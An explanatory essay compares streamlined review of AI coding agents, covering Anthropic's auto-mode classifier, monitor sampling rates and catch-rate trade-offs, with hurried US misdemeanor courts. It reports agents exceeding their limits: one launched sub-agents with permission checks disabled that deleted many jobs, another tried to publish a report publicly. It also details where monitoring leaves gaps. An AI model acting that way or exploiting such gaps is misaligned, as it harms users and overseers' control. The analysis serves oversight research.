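# How streamlining routine review can erode scrutiny in automated AI oversight

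## How AI systems are checked, and what streamlining changes

Companies that build or use AI systems check what those systems do through an oversight pipeline. This is a series of checks in which people and programs decide whether to let an action or output stand. Most of the work is routine review, meaning frequent checks on items that are mostly harmless and look alike, such as commands to approve, small code changes, and transcripts that a filter has flagged.

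Routine review is tedious and expensive, so developers streamline it by shortening, batching, dropping or automating steps. Critics compare this to the American misdemeanor courts, which handled large numbers of minor cases very quickly and often barely examined whether the charge was true. Defenders answer that people never read most of the items under review carefully anyway. Review pipelines for coding agents are a well-documented example. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files.

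### One task through the pipeline

Suppose an engineer at the AI company Anthropic asks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to cancel a nightly data job that has hung and fix the script behind it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the system first applies fixed rules to the easy actions an agent proposes. Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so those actions run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run, because version control, which saves earlier states of the code, lets a person inspect and undo them later. The agent can therefore open the script, find the fault and rewrite the line without asking anybody. It leaves a record of the changed lines and a transcript of the session.

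Cancelling the job is different because the command reaches outside the project, so it goes through an automated check. Before the command runs, a second AI model, called a classifier, compares it with what the engineer asked for and allows or blocks it. Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. The company's incident log describes a similar case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier is meant to block such a command because the target might belong to a colleague. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, both of which enter the transcript, and looks for a safer route.

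After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code shows the engineer a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the agent's next action. If nobody is there to answer, the process ends. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the older default, which was to ask for approval of every file write and shell command. The engineer decides at each prompt, but the record shows only a yes or a no, not whether the engineer read the command. That matters when users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

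Once the script works, the agent submits the fix as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks pull requests for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective analysis which suggests that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also sells a similar review tool. According to *Claude Code's AI Code Review and Karpathy's autoresearch* (2026), on the technology blog logdew, that tool can comment on a pull request, but only a person can approve it. Code review leaves the fullest record of any step, showing which lines changed, the comments on them, and who approved the change.

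The transcript remains after the merge, and other AI models monitor it. Anthropic described this monitoring in its April 2026 alignment risk update, a public assessment of the danger from its own models. One monitor covers the outputs of agents in the most common setups when those outputs include extended reasoning. Another checks prompts and outputs together, in a 25% sample of the exchanges in which those agents take an action and in 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A further stage filters out common false alarms and summarizes the rest, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. The number was still about 50 in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is.

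A researcher who finds something strange in the engineer's transcript can escalate it. The report goes onto the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into it. They are more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. Investigators can reverse the action, search for similar ones, patch the monitors and change how the company trains later models.

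All of this depends on having a transcript. There was none in a case from Anthropic's August report, described on ai.rud.is. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led that agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

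### Four ways to make a step cheaper

Shortening a step means spending less effort on each item. The researcher who reads 50 transcripts a week starts from summaries of the most worrying actions instead of hours of raw logs. Similarly, the classifier gives a quick yes or no on each command and reasons at length only about those its first check would block. This saves a lot of effort, but the review misses whatever the summary or quick check leaves out.

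Batching lets one decision cover many items. An engineer who is tired of prompts can click "don't ask again", or write a rule that approves every future command of a certain form. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python command allows nearly everything, because a Python script can do most of what a shell can. If an engineer writes that rule to approve a harmless script, it will also approve a script that deletes data three weeks later.

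Dropping a step means that no person or system performs the check. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses all permissions, and 25% of interactive sessions start in it. Sampling drops the check for only some cases. A monitor that reviews 25% of exchanges skips the other 75%. The rule that lets edits inside the project run unchecked is also a partial drop, although code review comes later.

Automating a step means letting software make the decision. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that users depend on.

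Automating a step can raise or lower scrutiny, depending on how the step was done before. Auto mode sets aside any approval rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so commands that users had approved in bulk are checked again. Anthropic says its classifier is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched permissions off, but arguably a step back for someone who approved every action with care. The effect on code review is also ambiguous. According to internal figures reported by logdew, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its automated reviewer. The extra comments presumably come from the software, so the rise is good evidence that fewer changes go through without comment, but weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed them.

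### Measuring a reviewer

Comparing a review step before and after streamlining requires three numbers. The base rate is the share of items that are bad before anyone reviews them. The catch rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of good items that the reviewer wrongly stops. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 commands, with a base rate of 2%, a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

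| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad commands | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good commands | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

This reviewer is fairly good, but nearly three in four of the commands it stops are harmless, mainly because bad commands are rare. If only 2 commands in 1,000 were bad and the reviewer were just as accurate, about one in 29 of the commands it stopped would be bad.

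Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because someone who approved every command without looking would score higher than the reviewer in the table. That person would be right on 980 commands, compared with the reviewer's 949.

There is also a trade-off between catch rate and false alarm rate. When Anthropic tested its classifier for the March 2026 launch, adding a slower second look at whatever the quick look had flagged cut the false alarm rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. False alarms are easier to notice than misses because they stop people's work. A miss looks like any other approval until something breaks, so a developer who wants to know the catch rate has to test for it, for instance by planting bad items. A team that tunes its checks by complaints will hear mostly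 about false alarms, which biases streamlining toward reducing them.

A correct alert doesn't help if the person who receives it doesn't believe it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

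### Why developers streamline

The volume of AI-written code creates pressure to streamline review. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company statements that AI writes 75% of new code at Google and 80% at OpenAI. The companies may count differently, so the differences between these percentages mean little, but AI now writes most new code at all three.

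The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But the quantity still matters for review, because somebody has to read each line or decide not to.

OpenAI measures the same shift in workdays. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On average, a researcher who spent the whole day watching agents would have about three days of work to follow. The agents still need people. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

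So people become the slow part of the process. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) says that approving each command holds up the work once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Outside the companies, Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests from 224 organizations with open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. They read this as a sign of reduced attention. Each line does get less attention, but reviewers may not be working less, because regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, and the same effort spread over more lines would also lower the rate.

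Developers can instead slow production to the speed of review. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when training environments were arriving faster than its systems could vet them. The company says it froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems during that time. Such a freeze delays work on whatever it covers by a month, and streamlining is attractive because it is meant to keep the checks without the delay.

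Automating routine checks could plausibly improve oversight where human review was already weak. In Anthropic's own experiment, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. If software does the routine work better, engineers and researchers can spend their time on risky deployments and strange transcripts. But they may also lose the habit of looking, hear less about small mistakes, and start to treat serious cases the way they treated routine ones.

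## What happened in the misdemeanor courts

In US law, a misdemeanor is a lesser crime, usually punishable by at most a year in jail. American courts handle these cases in bulk, and legal scholars have documented for decades how little time the courts spend on each one. Misdemeanor courts are relevant to AI oversight because they carry out a kind of routine review. After police make an arrest, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges should check the charge before it becomes a conviction. A court that convicts someone on an unfounded charge makes the same sort of mistake as a reviewer who approves a harmful command.

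### From arrest to plea

Driving on a suspended license is a typical charge. In *Misdemeanors*, the law professor Alexandra Natapoff writes that it makes up as much as 30% of some courts' caseloads, and that the suspension often results from a traffic fine the driver could not afford. After the arrest, the court may set bail, a sum the driver pays now and gets back when the case ends. Many courts take the amount from a fixed schedule without asking whether this driver is likely to flee. A driver who can't pay stays in jail, sometimes longer than the sentence would last, and pleading guilty may be the quickest way to get out.

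A prosecutor then decides whether the arrest justifies a charge. A Vera Institute study found that prosecutors in Mecklenburg, North Carolina, declined only 3 or 4% of arrests. In Baltimore and New York, up to half of misdemeanor arrests are dropped at some stage. Some courts have no prosecutor, so the defendant has to bargain with the officer who made the arrest.

The driver may not have a lawyer either. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution guarantees a lawyer only to defendants who are jailed or could be jailed under the terms of their probation, and many courts don't provide one even then. A chief justice of South Carolina said at a public meeting that her state did not always follow the rule because it lacked the resources. Public defenders, where they exist, are often overloaded. Natapoff (2019) reports in *The High Stakes of Low-Level Criminal Justice* that the American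 Bar Association recommends at most 300 misdemeanor cases a year for each lawyer, while defenders in Chicago, Atlanta and Miami have had more than 2,000.

Many cases end at arraignment, the hearing where the defendant must answer the charge. The defendant pleads guilty, or pleads "no contest", which means accepting the conviction without admitting the crime. The judge usually imposes court costs and a fine, and the conviction may affect the defendant's job or housing for years. Almost all convictions come from such pleas. In New York City, fewer than 1% of misdemeanor cases go to trial.

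*The Scale of Misdemeanor Justice* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2018) estimates that prosecutors and police file 13.2 million misdemeanor cases a year in the United States. Felony cases number three or four million, so misdemeanors make up roughly 80% of state criminal caseloads. Nobody has an exact count, because at least ten states do not track these cases centrally and hundreds of municipal courts publish no figures. When Natapoff asked Maine's court administrators for a breakdown of their misdemeanor caseload, they said their computer system was too old to produce one. Courts that can't count their convictions are unlikely to notice an increase in wrongful ones.

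### Three minutes in Florida

For *Three-Minute Justice* (2011), University of Tampa criminologists Smith and Maddan sent observers, mostly students, into courtrooms in 21 of Florida's 67 counties in the spring and summer of 2010. The observers watched 1,649 arraignments, recorded each one on a 16-page form, and then looked up the case outcomes on court and jail websites. The average arraignment lasted 2.93 minutes, and 82% ended within three minutes.

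That average rests on 1,029 cases because a coding error erased many timings. It also includes people who pleaded not guilty, whose arraignments can reasonably be short because any examination of the charge comes later. But hearings with guilty or no-contest pleas were nearly as quick. Of those with a recorded time, more than four in five took three minutes or less.

The content of those hearings is better evidence of scrutiny than their length. The courts checked for consent more often than they checked the facts. Prosecutors gave a factual basis for the plea, meaning facts that would make the defendant guilty, in only 29% of the cases where the observers recorded an answer. In 67% of cases, judges asked whether the plea was voluntary, and in 39% they asked whether defendants understood that they were giving up the right to make the state prove its case.

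Two-thirds of defendants arrived at arraignment without a lawyer. Florida charges $50 to apply for a public defender and at least another $50 for using one, which gives poor defendants a reason to go without. About 80% of defendants without a lawyer pleaded guilty or no contest at arraignment, compared with 64% of those with a public defender and 61% of those with a private lawyer. Lawyers probably make people less willing to plead, but people with a good defense or a serious charge may also be more likely to get a lawyer, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of legal advice.

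The few cases that continued past arraignment suggest that closer review finds bad charges. Of the 485 defendants who pleaded not guilty at arraignment, 69% later changed their plea, 17% lost at trial and 14% won. Nearly half of those who kept their plea won. They presumably had unusually good defenses, and an acquittal doesn't prove innocence, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to everyone who pleaded guilty in three minutes.

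The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published the study, with money from the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute. Its main recommendation is to give every misdemeanor defendant a lawyer, which the association's members have reason to welcome. That interest justifies skepticism about the recommendations, but it seems unlikely to have distorted a count of minutes. The sample is a bigger concern, because more than half of the cases came from four counties.

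Alisa Smith, the study's lead author, returned to the subject a decade later. *Rushed Justice and Linguistic Marginalization* (Smith, Stice and Izes, 2025) describes 45 court sessions that research assistants observed in 2022 in two neighboring, unnamed courts in the Southeast. The plea hearings they recorded lasted 2 minutes and 49 seconds on average, which is very close to the Florida figure. But that average comes from at most 25 hearings, all with defendants who pleaded without a lawyer, so it is weak evidence of how long misdemeanor hearings usually take.

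The newer study better shows how courts get through cases so quickly. In the larger court, armed bailiffs handed out a form for giving up the rights to a lawyer and a trial before the judge arrived. In five of the eight hearings that Smith and colleagues analyzed closely, the judge relied entirely on that form, asking little more than whether the defendant had signed and understood it. When the researchers asked defendants why they had gone ahead without a lawyer, they often said they wanted to get it over with. Smith and colleagues compare this to accepting a website's terms of service unread, which is much like approving an agent's command without looking at it.

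### Two explanations for the speed

Courts might work this fast because they have too many cases to examine properly, or because they are no longer trying to find out who is guilty.

In 1972 the Supreme Court warned that the number of misdemeanor cases could create "an obsession for speedy dispositions, regardless of the fairness of the result", and it compared the process to an assembly line. According to this overload explanation, the people in the courtroom would examine each charge if they could, but the caseload forces them to cut corners.

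Malcolm Feeley's study of the lower court in New Haven, *The Process Is the Punishment* (1979), describes many shortcuts. Half of the defendants had no lawyer, officials told people their rights in groups, and most cases took a few seconds. Feeley thought comparing the court to an assembly line made it sound too orderly. He preferred to compare it to a supermarket because its decisions were so casual and confused. The title refers to the burdens of being a defendant, such as lost wages and repeated trips to court. For a minor charge, these can be worse than the sentence, so even an innocent person may prefer to plead guilty.

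New York City's experience suggests that overload alone does not explain hasty convictions. In the 1990s its police adopted "broken windows" policing, based on the theory that strict enforcement against minor disorder prevents serious crime. Misdemeanor arrests rose from 65,000 in 1980 to 251,000 in 2010. But the conviction rate fell from 44% before the policy to about 20% for most of the years that followed, according to *Justice in Wonderland*, a book review in the *Texas Law Review*. Dismissals rose from around 30% of cases to more than 50%.

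*Misdemeanorland* (2018), by Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a Yale sociologist and law professor who had also worked as a defense lawyer, combines three decades of official data with more than three years of fieldwork in New York's courts. She argues that the conviction rate fell because the courts had largely stopped asking whether a defendant committed the crime. Under what she calls managerial justice, they instead asked what sort of person the defendant was and whether that person could follow rules.

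Kohler-Hausmann describes three techniques. "Marking" means keeping a record of each arrest and its outcome, which prosecutors use to decide what to offer next time. "Procedural hassle" covers holding cells, long waits and missed days of work. "Performance" means giving defendants something to do, such as completing community service or a treatment program, or just arriving on time, and watching whether they do it. Each return to court brings a harsher response.

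The most common tool is an adjournment in contemplation of dismissal. The court puts the case on hold, usually for six months to a year, and drops it if the defendant meets certain conditions. A person with no record who is charged with petty theft will typically get one, with a day of community service or a short program. Someone who has already had one will instead be offered a plea to a noncriminal violation, and the next offer after that is a misdemeanor conviction.

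The case of a man the book calls Malik shows how little guilt could matter. Police arrested him for possessing marijuana and an illegal type of knife. The prosecutor admitted having no evidence for the marijuana charge and then failed to show that the knife was illegal, but still insisted on a day of community service and a conditional dismissal because Malik had earlier weapon convictions. A good record of court attendance, by contrast, could help a defendant. Another prosecutor saw nothing horrible in letting a fare-evasion case lapse if the defendant had shown up to court five times.

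On Kohler-Hausmann's account, officials drifted into this system because they had too many cases to investigate and did not think every minor offense deserved punishment. Both explanations therefore involve overload, but they point to different remedies. More judges and lawyers should help if the courts are doing a bad job of determining guilt, but if the courts have switched to a different question, extra staff may only help them answer that question more thoroughly. A team reviewing AI agents could similarly drift into judging commands by an agent's track record instead of by what each command would do.

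New York's surge was also unusual. Stevenson and Mayson found that misdemeanor arrests and case filings had both fallen markedly across the country in the years before 2018. Arrest rates for almost every type of misdemeanor had been declining for at least two decades, and in nearly every state with data the overall rate was lower in 2014 than in 1995. Misdemeanor courts were already fast when Feeley visited New Haven in the 1970s and still were in Florida in 2010, well into this decline, so a rising caseload can't be the only reason for their speed.

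### Arrests that nobody screens

Natapoff accepts much of Kohler-Hausmann's description but doubts that New York's courts had stopped trying to determine guilt. New York gives every misdemeanor defendant a lawyer, which most places don't, and many of those lawyers fight hard. Natapoff argues that the conviction rate fell because they made convictions hard to obtain, so prosecutors settled for conditional dismissals and minor pleas.

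One of her examples comes from the Bronx Defenders, a public defense office. In 2011 and 2012 it chose 54 marijuana cases in which the client wanted to fight and had a plausible legal argument, and brought in a large Manhattan law firm to help. Prosecutors or judges dismissed 30% of those cases, about twice the usual rate, but only after nine months on average. Most of the other clients gave in and accepted a conditional dismissal or a plea. The example shows how much work it took to get anyone to look at the merits, but it isn't a fair measure of what a good lawyer adds, because the lawyers had chosen promising cases.

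New York also kept convicting people in large numbers. The 20% conviction rate leaves out another 30% of cases that ended in conviction for a noncriminal violation, usually disorderly conduct, which can still bring up to 15 days in jail. About 100,000 people a year left court with a conviction of some kind. A public defender told one client that a disorderly conduct plea was what prosecutors offered "innocent people with records".

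Natapoff is especially critical of the prosecutors. They could have handled the large number of arrests by rejecting the weak ones at the start, but they declined only 7 to 12%. In Baltimore, police supervisors and prosecutors rejected 16% of all arrests before a defense lawyer was involved, and up to 25% for some public-order offenses. New York's prosecutors later dismissed another 12 to 15% of cases outright, but the most common reason was that the deadline for a speedy trial had passed, which has no bearing on whether the charge was true.

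One New York prosecutor said that the office would dismiss a case if it had proof that the defendant was not guilty, which reverses the burden of proof. In one case, police had accused a man of dodging a subway fare with a pass meant for disabled riders. His employer, a social services agency, wrote a letter explaining that he carried the pass because his job was to accompany disabled people on the subway. The prosecutor would not drop the charge, because the man could not prove that he had never swiped the wrong card.

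Natapoff argues that if prosecutors rarely decline to charge people who are arrested, and nearly everyone charged pleads guilty, the police in effect decide who is convicted. The later checks still take place, but they add very little information. This suggests that the number of stages in an AI pipeline is a poor measure of how much scrutiny an item gets. It would be better to know how often later stages disagree with earlier ones, and why.

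Prosecutors can screen more strictly when they want to. In 2012 the Bronx district attorney stopped pursuing trespass cases on police reports alone, after a civil rights lawsuit and evidence that officers were arresting people in public housing without good reason. Two years later Brooklyn's district attorney cut back on marijuana prosecutions, partly because of racial disparities in arrests. The change in the Bronx required pressure from outside the courts because routine handling of individual cases had not corrected the problem.

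This system disproportionately burdened Black and Latino people, who in 2015 made up 81% of New York's misdemeanor arrests but about 53% of its population. Natapoff therefore rejects the idea that managerial justice was lenient because the courts could have convicted even more people. In her view, a government that creates so many minor cases deserves no credit for punishing only some of them.

### The case for mass procedures

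Courts can handle cases in bulk without ignoring the facts. In *Managerial Courts*, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2026) defend some of the systems that state courts have built for debt, eviction and family cases, which are civil disputes rather than misdemeanors. They use "managerial" for courts that manage their own work with standard procedures, specialized staff and data, whereas Kohler-Hausmann uses it for courts that manage defendants.

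In Miami-Dade County, Florida, home foreclosure filings rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000 within a few years. Jennifer Bailey, the judge in charge of the civil division, concluded that the court could not "judge our way out". It hired case managers to read each file first and attach a cover sheet pointing out legal problems and gaps in the evidence. A 53-page handbook gave judges standard instructions and checklists. The court also set up a mediation program to settle some cases without a judge.

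Judges have long worried about this approach. In 1982 Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell warned that courts were turning into bureaucracies and might end up dispensing "wholesale justice". Engstrom and colleagues reply that the traditional alternative often works badly. It depends on two sides presenting their own evidence to a neutral judge, but in most American civil cases today only one side has a lawyer. They argue that in such cases a system designed by the court will often be more accurate and more efficient. They accept that some of these practices may violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but think that due process may require others.

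This is a serious argument for streamlining. Miami's cover sheets spared judges some reading, but also showed them questions about evidence they might otherwise have missed. The rights-waiver form in the misdemeanor courts saved time too, but it checked only that the defendant had agreed. Both are standard paperwork, so standardization itself can't be what erodes scrutiny. It matters more which questions the paperwork includes. The foreclosure numbers explain why Miami needed a new system, but they don't show how many faulty foreclosures it caught.

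### The argument applied to AI oversight

These scholars are writing about courts, not about the oversight of AI systems. Engstrom and colleagues come closest, because they discuss AI tools that courts use on their own caseloads. The Los Angeles Superior Court, for instance, has announced plans to automate part of its review of default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The warning about AI oversight is an argument by analogy, built on the court record, and it has five premises:

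1. Routine review catches real errors.
2. Streamlining routine review lowers the catch rate.
3. Cheaper review raises the number of items that need reviewing.
4. Errors in approved items mostly go unseen.
5. Serious review needs those errors in order to work well.

If all of this is true, streamlining the review of minor items will eventually damage the review of dangerous ones, even though no single minor item matters much. The claim about volume makes the problem larger, but the argument holds without it. The claims about unseen errors and about serious review are essential, because without them streamlining would only let through some extra minor mistakes, which might be acceptable.

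The evidence from the courts gives decent support to the idea that routine review catches errors. When Florida defendants insisted on a trial, they often won, and when Bronx lawyers insisted on a hearing, they doubled the dismissal rate. Showing that streamlining lowered the catch rate is harder, because nobody knows how many of the people who pleaded guilty were innocent. Without that number, nobody can calculate a catch rate for a fast court or a careful one. Natapoff reports that many misdemeanor defendants plead guilty to crimes they demonstrably did not commit, which proves that the courts miss errors but doesn't prove that slower courts would miss fewer.

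Most of the record suggests that fast processing does not by itself bring in more cases. In New York, the police made more arrests first, and the courts adapted afterward. Fast processing may have allowed the policy to continue, since the city could never have held a quarter of a million trials a year. But across the country, caseloads fell while quick pleas remained common.

There is good evidence that errors go unseen. Appeals are rare, many courts publish no data, and in the Florida study judges told only 24% of the people sentenced at arraignment that they could appeal.

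The final premise has the least support. None of this research shows that felony courts became worse because misdemeanor courts were careless, though there are two plausible links. First, a mistaken plea to a minor charge may count against someone in a more serious case later. In Florida, for example, a third offense of petty theft or of driving on a suspended license can bring a felony charge. Second, prosecutors' offices usually assign their newest lawyers to misdemeanors, and Natapoff cites research showing that new prosecutors are often more deferential to the police. It is reasonable to worry that lawyers who get used to leaving arrests unchecked might take the habit with them to felony work, but so far this is only a guess.

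### How AI oversight differs

The guilty plea has no real counterpart in AI review. A plea ends the inquiry because the defendant gives up the right to one, often under pressure. Jail is the harshest form of that pressure. Only about 8% of the Florida defendants were still in custody at arraignment, but they were more likely than others to plead guilty. Many defendants who were free also pleaded guilty to avoid coming back. In AI review, a reviewer can examine an agent's command whatever the agent says about it. The pressure is on the reviewer, who often wants to get on with the work.

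Mistakes in court and in AI oversight also harm different people. An innocent person who pleads guilty knows that the conviction is wrong, even if complaining is slow and expensive. A harmful command may hurt someone who never finds out that an agent was involved, so AI errors could be even harder to see than court errors. But defendants have a right to a fair hearing, so a three-minute hearing can wrong them even when it reaches the correct result. A command is not owed a hearing, so a very fast check is a problem only if it lets harmful commands through or blocks useful ones.

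Courts have opposing parties, at least in principle. A defense lawyer's job is to find weaknesses in the prosecution's case, and the New York record suggests that this makes a difference when the lawyer has time. Most review of AI agents has no opposing party. The engineer at a permission prompt is both the judge and the person who wants the task finished. A developer can add an opponent by assigning a second model to look for reasons to block the command, but has to choose to build it.

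Capacity is also easier to expand in AI oversight than in the courts. A county can't hire a thousand judges in a month, but a company can often buy enough computing power to check every command its agents propose. If overload ruined the misdemeanor courts, AI oversight may be able to avoid the same problem. More computing power helps only with the automated checks, however, not with the transcripts that people read themselves, and it doesn't fix a check that tests for the wrong thing.

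An AI developer can measure how streamlining affects the catch rate by planting bad items in the review queue before and after the change. Nobody can work out that effect for the misdemeanor courts, since no court could put innocent people on trial to find out whether the judge would notice.

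## What makes a review task low-stakes

Streamlining is easiest to defend when the items under review are minor, because a faster check then does little damage even if it catches less. This defense depends on knowing which tasks are minor, and common labels are a poor guide. For example, the law classifies a crime as a misdemeanor by its maximum sentence, which is little help in predicting how a conviction will affect the defendant's life.

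### A definition

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. By this definition, a review task is low-stakes if one mistake does little harm and people can notice and correct mistakes before they add up.

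Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Suppose an AI system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any one decision can matter, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay before correction, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on the results of one decision in time for the decision k steps later. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within a fixed multiple of ρk√T. In a personal note, the blogger awestover suggests a delay of one to three months.

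The square root means the system has to improve as it goes. If it makes a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on its total loss rises only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. But the limit is only useful if ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a classifier reviews 5,000 commands a week, and the worst command it could wrongly approve would cost $100. If its developers need a week to learn of a mistake and fix the cause, they risk at most $500,000. If they need four weeks, they risk up to $2 million on the same kind of commands.

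Whether a task is low-stakes therefore depends on both the feedback and the items. To argue that a system can meet the goal, Christiano first assumes that developers can calculate how good or bad each decision was. He admits that they can't, partly because some consequences take years to appear. If no error signal ever arrives, even tiny mistakes can accumulate without limit.

This makes one common argument for streamlining circular. A developer says that a task needs less checking because mistakes are small and easy to fix, but the checking may be how people find the mistakes. The argument is stronger when something other than the review reveals mistakes, such as an automated test that fails when the code is broken or a colleague who complains that a job has disappeared.

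People also have to understand what they see. Christiano describes a world in which any big change takes thousands of steps, none of which matters much on its own. An AI system could still do enormous damage there if nobody understood the steps.

### Routine, reversible and usually harmless

A routine task isn't necessarily low-stakes, though the two are easy to confuse. Screening luggage at an airport is very routine, and almost every bag is harmless, but one missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. Unfamiliar tasks can also be low-stakes, such as reviewing an odd name that an agent proposes for a temporary file.

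A review task can be high-stakes even if most items are harmless, because the bad ones may do serious damage. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate in ordinary sessions is presumably much lower, because these sessions already looked suspicious. But the same kind of permission prompt can cover both overwriting a scratch file and deleting rows from a live database.

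Reversibility matters more, but it isn't enough either. An engineer can undo a bad edit only after someone notices that it is bad. Undoing an action also may not undo its effects. A company that takes down a file it published by mistake can't take back the copies. And some irreversible actions are trivial, such as sending a colleague a message with a typo.

The stakes also depend on circumstances that may not appear in the command. An agent that uploads code to its team's private repository is doing ordinary work, but the same upload to a public repository is a leak. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt. A command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless when there are no unsaved changes, but can otherwise destroy a day's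 work.

A rule that approves commands by their wording would treat these cases the same. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it allows an upload, and checks for unsaved changes before a reset. A person could look up the same facts, but would have to stop to do so at every prompt. Automating these checks could make the sorting more accurate as well as faster.

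### What a minor charge can cost

A misdemeanor conviction can show up in employers' and landlords' background checks, and some minor convictions can lead to deportation for people who are not US citizens. These consequences come long after the hearing, and the judge and prosecutor may never hear about them.

The best evidence that these decisions matter comes from *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2023), which examines whether prosecuting people for nonviolent misdemeanors changes how likely they are to get into trouble again. It uses cases from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. The county assigned cases to prosecutors more or less at random, and some prosecutors were more lenient than others, so some defendants escaped prosecution only because they happened to get a lenient prosecutor. The study estimates what difference this made. Simply comparing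 people who were and weren't prosecuted would be misleading, because prosecutors may drop cases against the people least likely to reoffend.

Not being prosecuted reduced these defendants' chance of facing a new criminal complaint within two years by 53% and the number of new complaints by 60%. The Colorado Department of Public Safety's *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021), a summary of an earlier version, reports a sample of 67,553 cases over more than a decade. Prosecutors dropped 21% of these cases at arraignment, and 74% of the cases they pursued ended without a conviction.

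So convictions alone probably don't explain the effect. Agan and colleagues found that it was largest for people with no previous criminal record, which suggests that much of the harm comes from acquiring one. If so, the decision to prosecute can matter a great deal even when the court later dismisses the charge.

The estimate applies to borderline defendants, whose treatment depended on which prosecutor they got. It doesn't show that prosecutors should drop every minor case, since people might commit more crimes if they knew they wouldn't be prosecuted. A later policy change offers some evidence on whether they would. A new district attorney, Rachael Rollins, told her office not to prosecute a list of nonviolent misdemeanors without a good reason. During her first ten months, the share of nonviolent misdemeanor cases that the office dropped rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, according to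 the legal news service Law360. Agan and colleagues found no apparent rise in reported crime.

The study measures how much the decision to charge matters, not how many of the defendants were innocent. It also shows how feedback can mislead. A prosecutor who charges someone with petty theft and sees the same person back in court a year later is likely to conclude that the first charge was justified. But the first charge may have helped cause the second. No prosecutor could have discovered this from individual cases, and researchers needed tens of thousands of cases to find the pattern.

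### When small errors add up

Even when each mistake does little harm, the total harm depends on how many mistakes there are and whether they share a cause. Suppose an automated reviewer checks a million commands a year, and each harmful command it approves costs $20 to clean up.

In one version, the errors are independent. Each command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a harmful one that the reviewer approves, whatever happened with the others. The expected number of mistakes is 1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. A company can plan for a loss of about $20,000 and might reasonably accept it, because having people spend 30 seconds on each command would take more than 8,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs.

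In the other version, all the errors come from one fault. Suppose 10,000 of the million commands send data to an outside address that looks like an internal one. There is a one-in-ten chance that the reviewer can't tell the difference, in which case it approves all 10,000. Otherwise it blocks them all.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
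| Likely range | 900 to 1,100 | 0 (90% chance) or 10,000 (10% chance) |
| Expected cost | $20,000 | $20,000 |
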